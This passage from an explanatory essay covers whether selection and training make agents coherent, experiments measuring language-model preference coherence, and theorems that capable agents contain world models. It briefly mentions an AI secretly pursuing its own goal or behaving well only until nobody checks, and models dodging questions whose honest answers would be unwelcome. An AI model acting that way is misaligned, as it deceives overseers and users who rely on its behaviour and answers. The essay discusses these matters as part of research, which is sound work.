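This result depends on how the model treats time and age. Robatto and Szentes found that shared risk makes no difference if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't vary with age, but that it usually matters when they do. People seem to dislike shared risk. In an experiment by Oprea and Robalino, people earned money for each box they stacked, but lost it all if a laser fired at a random height hit their stack. They stacked fewer boxes when the same shot decided the payoffs of 30 other people, even though their own choice had no effect on the others.

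### Animals that seem to choose in circles

Fitness-maximizing animals can also look as though they have circular preferences. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that this can happen because an option the animal doesn't choose now may insure it against bad luck later. A small example with invented numbers has the same feature. An animal must survive two days and has enough fat to go one day without food. It can spend each day in either of the same two places.

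| Place | Chance of escaping predators | Chance of finding food |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 100% | 20% |
| Meadow | 95% | 100% |
| Marsh | 90% | 50% |

If the choice is between burrow and meadow, the animal should start in the burrow. It will probably find no food there, but it can go to the meadow the next day. Its chance of survival is 96%, compared with 95% if it starts in the meadow. If the choice is between meadow and marsh, the meadow is better in both respects. But if the choice is between marsh and burrow, the animal should start in the marsh, which gives it a 65% chance of survival instead of 56%. A hungry animal can't rely on the marsh, so it should look for food while it still has some fat.

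The animal therefore chooses burrow over meadow, meadow over marsh, and marsh over burrow. It still maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. Its choices look circular only if we describe them as choices between places and ignore what will be available tomorrow. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* gives much the same explanation of a later result, in which the options available now carry information about the future.

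An animal's condition can also mislead observers. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments that reproduced violations others had found, then eliminated them by removing differences in the animals' energy reserves. Changing the reserves alone could also produce violations. Cyclic choices are therefore weak evidence that selection has failed to make an animal coherent.

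### Firms and traders

Economists have used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive if they make profits, whatever their motives and however they decide. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) summarize him as arguing that firms can't maximize profits, but that economists can model them as if they did, because markets favour the firms that best fit their circumstances.

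But in Alchian's account a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. A company that wastes money through inconsistent decisions can last for decades if its competitors are no better. The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection also needs a way for successful behaviour to persist and spread. If a firm did well without consciously maximizing, other firms may not be able to learn what it did right. He added that weak competition reduces selection pressure.

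Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) examines whether markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. In complete markets, where traders can insure against or bet on every possible event, survival depends only on a trader's beliefs and patience. All else equal, these markets favour traders who learn by conditionalization and whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. Among these traders, they favour those with fewer possibilities to learn about.

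To see why beliefs matter, suppose two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin. Ann thinks heads has probability 0.5, and Bob thinks it has probability 0.7. Bob puts more of his money on heads, so his wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after heads and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after tails. One head and one tail leave him with 84% of his earlier relative wealth, so he typically falls behind by about 8% a round. But Bob can make up for this if he is more patient. If Ann values each round's consumption at 0.9 times the previous round's, and Bob at 0.99 times, Bob saves more, and his relative wealth is multiplied by a further 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 each round. That is just enough for him to outlast Ann despite his wrong belief about the coin.

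Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these complete markets, although they were decisive in the repeated bet. One difference is that Blume and Easley's traders also choose how much to save. When markets are incomplete, traders' utility functions can also affect survival, and accurate beliefs no longer guarantee an advantage. For example, a trader who overestimates an investment's return may therefore save more and end up richer than someone who judged it correctly.

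All of these traders maximize expected utility, so the model can't show whether markets drive out incoherent traders.

### What this implies for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually aims at the highest average reward, so the behaviour it teaches depends on what earns the reward. If a system plays the repeated bet and its reward is its final wealth, a perfect training process would teach it to stake everything. If the reward is the logarithm of its final wealth, it should learn to stake one-sixth. If it earns a single point for finishing with more than $100, it should learn to stop betting as soon as it is ahead. Each of these policies is coherent, and an agent with different preferences might consider any of them foolish.

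Real training also covers only a sample of the possible outcomes. In a 100-round version of the bet, a million training runs would probably include none with as many as 76 heads, although such runs supply most of the average reward for staking everything. The system might then learn to bet cautiously even though staking everything has a higher average reward.

The biological and economic models give some reason to expect training to remove waste, if the waste lowers the reward in situations that come up often enough. They don't predict what a trained system will prefer. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and it produced animals that want food. Training may likewise produce a system whose preferences matched the reward only in training, or one with no real preferences. The models also describe competition between whole types, while training usually changes a single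 network in small steps. Training may therefore settle on a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would get more reward.

*Agency and Coherence* gives another reason why the pressure may be weaker in training. It describes replicators with random reflexes, some of which keep undoing their own work. Replicators that avoid this reach useful situations more often and so leave more copies. Once coherent replicators are common, they can actively exploit the others, which makes incoherence much more harmful. A model trained alone has no such rivals, so incoherence hurts it only through the traps that happen to be in its environment, though the post says that even this weaker pressure adds up with enough training.

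Coherence may also slow an agent down. A commenter on that post compared a perfectly coherent agent with one that works 1% faster but has a 1% chance of error at each step. On any task of up to 68 steps, the faster agent is more likely than not to make no errors and so finish first.

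## How coherent present AI models are

Selection gives some reason to expect coherent behaviour from trained systems, but to find out how coherent a particular system is, someone has to measure it. Researchers have done this mostly with language models, and they have used the word "coherence" for at least three different things:

- *Consistent preferences*: the model's choices between outcomes fit a single utility function.
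- *Consistent errors*: when the model fails at a task, it fails in the same way each time.
- *Staying on task*: the model pursues one goal through a long series of actions without drifting or undoing its own work.

The theorems concern only consistent preferences, and an agent can easily have these without behaving consistently in other ways, or the reverse. An agent with circular pizza preferences that makes the same three losing trades every day has consistent errors but inconsistent preferences. An expected-utility maximizer has consistent preferences, but if it is indifferent between two answers, it may give a different one each time. And a model could work for hours on whatever its user assigns without having settled preferences about anything else.

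### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the positions of the two outcomes. With 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close and on outcomes they had asked about least.

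Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If a kayak has mean 1, a parrot has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. The formula tolerates some inconsistency, but the outcome with the higher mean must always win more than half the time. Preferences that run in a circle therefore fit badly.

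The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets were circular, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by tossing a coin.

The researchers then asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This was also true when the model had to work out the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their odds. In these cases, the correlation between test score and gap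 was −0.68. A model with a small average gap could still have violations like Allais's, which appear only in particular pairs of lotteries.

Mazeika and colleagues also let the models answer freely, for instance about which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a clear tendency, but the fitted utilities leave many answers unexplained.

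### Order, wording and format

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" regardless of which outcome was labeled "A". Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split, made the utilities fit considerably better.

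But a 50–50 split could also come from a preferential gap. If the habit persisted after one outcome improved slightly, someone who controls the order of the options could use it to lead the model through Chang's money pump. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' firmer choices as a sign of complete preferences, but an agent with complete preferences can still be indifferent between many outcomes.

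The researchers also checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long stretches of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions. This is good evidence that each model's overall ranking of outcomes is stable, though choices between closely ranked ones could still flip.

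Other studies have found partly similar results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine models to choose among flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely choices stayed the same when the researchers changed the wording or the order. But different models made very different choices, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities of larger models converge.

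Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, pointed out that a language model's answers to a single question always fit some utilities. The model gives each possible next word a score and picks words with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the answer is a single word, this exactly matches a standard economic model of choice with noisy utilities. Testing coherence therefore requires checking whether the same utilities fit across different questions. In their tests with risky options, the models rarely made circular choices across separate questions, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Buchanan and Foster treat ignoring economically irrelevant features of a question as a separate requirement.

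Models have been less coherent when giving numerical answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $12 for one item and $10 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $2. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. However, the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so their answers are weaker evidence of how the models themselves choose.

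### Circles that noise doesn't explain

The most direct challenge to the idea that a model has a single utility function is Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They gave seven models every pair from lists of 50 items, asking about each pair in four wordings and both orders. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

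Chawla and colleagues tested models for *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model that follows a single ranking satisfies this condition if the same kind of random noise affects every item. Nearly every combination of model and task violated the condition by more than chance would allow, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

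Violations of strong stochastic transitivity don't rule out the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two hardly vary, but the third has a standard deviation of 3. The model will then pick the first over the second almost always, but the first over the third only about 75% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, although a single set of mean utilities fits them.

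Some of the violations are cycles, though, and these do contradict the formula. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it had several rankings and picked one at random for each answer. Suppose an agent has three equally likely rankings of pizza:

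- onion, pineapple, mushroom
- pineapple, mushroom, onion
- mushroom, onion, pineapple

The agent will choose onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion, each two-thirds of the time. Each of its rankings is consistent, but its usual choices run in a circle. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings like this to the models' answers, and the mixtures often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. The effective number of rankings varied widely across models and topics. For the self-driving car, it was 1 for Gemma 4 31B and nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For jokes, it was about 3 for Gemma 4 31B.

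Whether such an agent would lose money depends on how long it keeps a ranking. If it draws a new one for every trade, it will accept all three swaps in the standard money pump 8 times in 27, but if it keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation, it will never accept all three. We can't tell these cases apart by asking separate questions.

### Whether the preferences affect anything else

A good fit doesn't show that a model wants anything. If a model knew the population of every city, its answers to the city question would fit a utility function perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it wanted cities to be large. The answers about kayaks and poverty might likewise be judgments that don't affect what the model does in other situations.

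Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low.

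A panel of other models compared the entries without being told which was which. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an added instruction to make a strong effort won 76.8%, so the models were capable of better work.

The models didn't simply ignore the sponsor, though they may not have believed in it. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. An agent that maximized its fitted utilities in all its behaviour should work harder for an outcome it ranks higher, unless effort itself lowers its utility. The fitted utilities therefore describe the models' answers to direct questions well and their other behaviour poorly. Coherence in the theorems' sense requires one utility function to fit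 all of an agent's choices.

Other researchers have looked for preferences in choices that are less hypothetical. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios, such as a runaway trolley. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) objected that models still faced no real consequences in such scenarios. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models picked which of two questions (mostly from Quora) to answer and which of two professional assignments to start. The researchers stopped work on the assignments after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but the models didn't know this would happen.

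The models had clear preferences. In a separate test, they chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues mention a similar comparison by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

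### Random errors and systematic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the consistency of errors. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their work, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

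Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that is equally likely to answer 7 or 13 has the same error, all from variance. If a model is equally likely to answer 11 or 15, its bias² is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error is 13. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error *error-incoherence*, which here is 4/13, or about 31%.

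They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The models attempted most items at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used an analogous formula based on probabilities.

The most robust result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on programming problems that took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more error-incoherence and about the same accuracy. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

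The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though those results were noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret to mean that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

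### Criticism of the "hot mess" result

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper's measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

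The programming problems show how serious this is. Suppose a model's code fails a particular test with probability q. Its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error is q and its error-incoherence is 1 − q, which is the pass rate on that test. A model that fails one time in ten therefore scores 0.9, and a model that fails nine times in ten scores 0.1. The higher score is not evidence that the first model is less able to pursue a goal.

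RobertM also thought the original abstract was misleading about the effect of size, since in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the conclusions about alignment went too far. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. But an author defended the central idea in a longer reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. AI companies work hard to make errors rarer but don't try to change the mix of bias and variance in those that remain. An AI that secretly pursued its own goal would consistently produce the same bad outcome, which would show up as bias if the goal affected its answers during the test. An AI that behaved well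 until nobody was checking would show neither bias nor variance.

*The Hot Mess of AI* attributes the result about length to the model, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests that it may reflect the questions instead. A short argument might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one could support any of them, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them. The correlation may still help predict how failures on long tasks will look, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

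### Whether coherence rises with capability

The evidence so far suggests, with qualifications, that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a circle was −0.67. But some of the weaker models mostly picked whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and this habit creates circles. Without the models that strongly favored one position, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions and only −0.25 on professional assignments. Because only 13 models were left, the second figure could easily be due to chance.

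Wang and colleagues prefer to include models that choose by position, because such choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That's fair if the aim is only to measure how coherent the models are. But part of the trend then comes from better models paying more attention to what the options are, so the trend is weaker evidence that their values become better organized. The study's most capable models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

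Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between capability and the coherence of errors as inconsistent. Models could still be getting much better at staying on task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't correct mistakes, it will complete 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 90% of the time, even if all its remaining errors are random.

Several people who commented on the dispute thought this kind of coherence mattered most. One pointed out that AI companies are eager to do better on a benchmark that measures how long a task a model can complete, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Another argued that a system must keep to its purpose to solve new problems through long chains of reasoning. A third replied that a system can become more capable while its parts work together less well, citing Google, which is far more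 capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but probably less coherent.

Success on long tasks doesn't show that a model has one set of preferences, because the goal usually comes from the user. The same model can work steadily to defend a position in one conversation and attack it in another. A single utility function can fit both conversations if it counts the user's instructions as part of the outcome, but it may then describe little more than a tendency to follow instructions.

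## What competent behaviour implies about internal structure

An AI model that works steadily through a long task behaves like an agent. The last step of the inference from coherence is that such a system also works like an agent inside, searching for actions that achieve its goals. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He thought the question was too vague to answer and wanted definitions that would make the claim true but not trivial. One architecture he suggested has a goal and a *world model*, which is information for predicting how actions will affect the environment. It searches over possible outputs for one that, according to the model, leads to the goal.

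### The lookup table and its author

A giant lookup table seems to be a counterexample to the claim. It lists a response to every possible history of observations, so it can reproduce any agent's behaviour without comparing anything. The move table in the number game is a small example, since it plays exactly as well as the tree search.

Garrabrant didn't accept the lookup table as a direct counterexample, because perhaps the only way to produce a good table is to have an agent search for the right entries. A program could print every possible table without such a search, but someone would still have to pick out the good one. His fuller conjecture was that wherever there is agent-like behaviour, there is an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

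The fuller conjecture is more plausible, but it implies less about the program. If all the searching happened in the past, the program itself may do none. It may then fail to adapt when circumstances change, like the move table when the scores are reversed.

A commenter asked whether the Sphex wasp, which responds to a given stimulus the same way every time, is an agent or only part of a larger one that includes its ancestors' evolution. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to count evolution, but he suspected that evolution alone might not produce behaviour much more flexible than the wasp's without also producing a mesa-optimizer. If he was right, sufficiently flexible behaviour would be evidence of search in the animal itself.

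### What a theorem would have to show

In 2022 Wentworth described a version of the problem in enough detail that he would have been willing to judge entries for a prize. The task is to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process.

The word "robustly" excludes a lot. One commenter suggested a virus that makes a whole population cough and a program that uses a single security flaw to take over many computers, neither of which plans anything. Another answered that both would stop working once people developed a vaccine or fixed the flaw. A third thought the premise should require something like a thermostat that can hold a room's temperature while a hostile civilization tries to cool it.

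Wentworth also required a proof that the system contains a search and a world model as distinct parts. The search must receive a problem, return a plan and otherwise interact very little with the rest of the system, though it doesn't have to try every possible action. It must also be able to query the world model. He would not accept a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, and he named the standard coherence theorems as an example of such a proof. He would also reject a proof for environments with no hidden state.

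Another commenter doubted that a capable system has to separate modelling from planning. The commenter argued that for any agent that first builds a world model and then plans with it, we can write a program that mixes the two steps and arrives at the same plan without ever storing an overall picture of the world. Such a program generally needs more computation, so the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient programs keep modelling and planning separate.

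In 2024 Alex Altair, who led a small research team on the problem, sketched what a formal theorem might look like. Take a varied class of environments and a class of programs, and run every program in every environment for t steps. Keep only those programs that are at most ℓ long and whose overall performance is within d of the ideal. The theorem would be that every remaining program π satisfies

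structure(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, d, ℓ),

where structure(π) is 1 for an ideal agent and 0 for a lookup table, and ε approaches 0 as the runs get longer and the performance gap shrinks.

The environments have to vary because a simple trick can work perfectly in a narrow class of environments. For example, a program that always follows the left wall will solve any maze without loops. The limit on length rules out lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations, but it must leave enough room for an agent. The largest gap in the sketch is that Altair gave no way to calculate the structure function. He thought a disproof would be just as exciting, such as a kind of program that performs robustly well without any agent structure.

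Several theorems do get from performance to something internal. What they derive is a world model or a memory, though, and not a search.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is a 1970 theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts on a system to control some outcome, and a good one makes that outcome as predictable as possible.

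Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that, under several strong assumptions, it shows only that a good regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way instead of at random. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model, but it may give the same response to every state. A bath plug, for example, keeps the water level steady by staying in place, and it would be odd to conclude that the plug contains a model of the bath.

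In 2021 Wentworth repaired the theorem by having the regulator get its information before it learns its task. Suppose an agent reads a barometer in the morning and may keep only a short note. In the afternoon it learns which decision it must make. If the only possible decision is whether to take a free umbrella, the note can read "take it" whether the chance of rain is 60% or 70%. But if the agent might instead be offered, for 65 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, the note has to distinguish the two chances, because the agent should buy at 70% and refuse at 60%. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the note must preserve all the probabilities that the morning's information supports. The bath plug has only one task, so the repaired theorem doesn't require it to model anything.

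### Reading the odds from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations of the world. Many reinforcement-learning systems follow this approach and learn what to do without building a separate model of their environment. Richens and colleagues proved, however, that a sufficiently general agent must learn a model of its environment.

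The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It chooses among at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which requires the agent to reach some state or take some action immediately, on the next step, or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives, such as a maintenance robot having to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's policy specifies one action for each combination of goal and history so far.

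The main assumption is that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Here δ is the maximum regret, or proportional shortfall from the best performance. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a door with probability P, and we want to learn P from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

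- Press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The first button commits the robot to one alternative. If P is 0.6 and k is 5, the red alternative has a 37% chance of success and the blue one 63%, so a perfect agent presses blue. If k is 6, the chances are 62% and 38%, and it presses red. We raise k from 0 and record where the robot switches from blue to red. Here it switches at 6, so we estimate P as 6/10. We only need to observe the robot's first action, not the door. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives the whole world model.

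Our estimate is less precise when the agent is less competent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose either alternative as long as its choice has at least half the other's chance of success. It could then switch at 5, 6 or 7, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

To bound the error, let N be the number of pulls. The number of openings has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). The competence assumption implies that neither the chance of at least as many openings as the switching point nor the chance of at most as many can be very small. By a standard inequality about how much probability can lie far from the mean, the switching point is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of NP. The goal has depth n = 2N + 1, since it consists of one button press and two subgoals for each pull. Dividing by N therefore gives

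|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This bound is loose, because a perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13 openings out of 25 and the actual error would be only 0.02. Richens and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for nearly perfect agents with long goals.

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.75, the bound at depth 51 doubles to 0.2, but it falls back to 0.1 at depth 201. An agent can therefore fail most long tasks and still contain an accurate world model, provided its chance of success never falls below a fixed fraction of the best achievable.

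Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in a thousand pulls, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006 even for a perfect agent. This is six times the true probability, so the agent can treat the event as impossible without doing any worse.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose a robot is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action". Its choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If it pulls the lever to open the door, the chance of success could be 90% with the lever and 10% with anything else, or 2% and 1%. It could even be the same for every action, in which case any choice is perfect. Richens and colleagues use that last possibility to prove that no procedure can bound any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

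When a goal requires several results in a row, or a certain number of results in ten tries, a difference in probability gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

Richens had proved a related theorem with Tom Everitt in 2024. It shows that an agent that does well enough under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a button makes a lamp and a buzzer come on together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other, but it has to know this when somebody might disconnect the lamp.

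### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

The world models were extracted using simpler goals than those in the proof. The goal "at most 12 openings in 25 pulls" covers almost 17 million sequences, while the simpler goals compare just two, such as one opening against several failures in a row. If P, the chance of an opening, is 0.3, three failures in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these preferences, we can conclude that P lies between the solutions of P = (1 − P)⁴ and P = (1 − P)³, which are about 0.28 and 0.32.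 Comparing longer runs of openings with longer runs of failures narrows the range.

For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155, even at depth 600. Using deeper goals presumably recovered those agents' own mistakes more precisely.

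Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction worked anyway, because the agents' average regret was fairly low. However, the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, and the agents chose between two sequences by comparing the sequences' probabilities in those models. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden model can be recovered from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would form one.

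### Competence in place of the axioms

These proofs don't assume that the agent is coherent. Suppose three plans have a 50%, 55% and 60% chance of achieving its goal, and the agent chooses between two at a time. It could choose the 50% plan over the 60% plan, the 60% over the 55%, and the 55% over the 50%. These choices are circular, but the proofs allow all three when δ is 0.2, because even the worst one gives the agent 83% of the best available chance.

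Coherence doesn't imply a world model either. Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function, but it needs no information about how its twitches affect the world. Savage's theorem derives probabilities from coherent preferences, but those probabilities need not match the real ones. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, recovers the environment's actual probabilities to within the error bound.

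Another version of the argument covers an agent that plans well according to its own, possibly mistaken, model. Asking the same questions then recovers the agent's model rather than the true one. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

The theorem is about an agent that competently pursues whatever goals it is given. It implies nothing about what the agent would do without instructions, so it doesn't help show that the agent has goals of its own.

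### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random can hide some of what it knows. If it presses red or blue with equal probability whatever k is, its choices reveal nothing about the door. If it then does its best, it succeeds half the time, which is at least half of the best achievable chance, so Cifuentes requires δ to be below 0.5. The error still approaches zero as goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, 25 pulls and δ = 0, his bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1. He also proved that, for agents that don't randomize, two-sequence goals like those in the 20-state experiment are enough, with an error that shrinks roughly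 as (log N)/N.

His result for hidden states is that perfect performance requires the agent to know the probabilities, even if every state looks identical to it. This can hold because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. The agent can press a button, wander at random and eventually pull the lever enough times without ever noticing that it has done so, which means the only informed decision it makes is which button to press.

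The theorem holds, but it depends on an unusual way of testing an agent that can't see where it is, as Cifuentes acknowledges. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent to which all states look alike would need no knowledge of the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses tests better suited to hidden states. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will produce certain observations. If the chance is 80%, an agent that always bets yes wins 80% of the time, while one that bets no a tenth of the time wins 74% of the time, or 7.5% less often. An agent with low regret must therefore rarely bet on the less likely outcome, except in tests where the chance is close to 50%. Nayebi needs regret to be low only on average across the tests, whereas Richens and colleagues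 limit it for every goal.

When Nayebi applies this weaker assumption to environments without hidden states, part of the possible error in the recovered probabilities is proportional to the average regret, and longer goals don't remove that part. An agent that only has to do well on average can be badly wrong about a few transitions.

We also can't recover the probabilities themselves from simple bets, because an agent should bet yes whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructed pairs of environments whose probabilities differ in this way but whose best bets are always the same. To recover the probabilities, we can offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses the same method to find the utility of pineapple pizza. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error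 (root mean square) is at most 0.05. Average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15.

### What an agent has to remember

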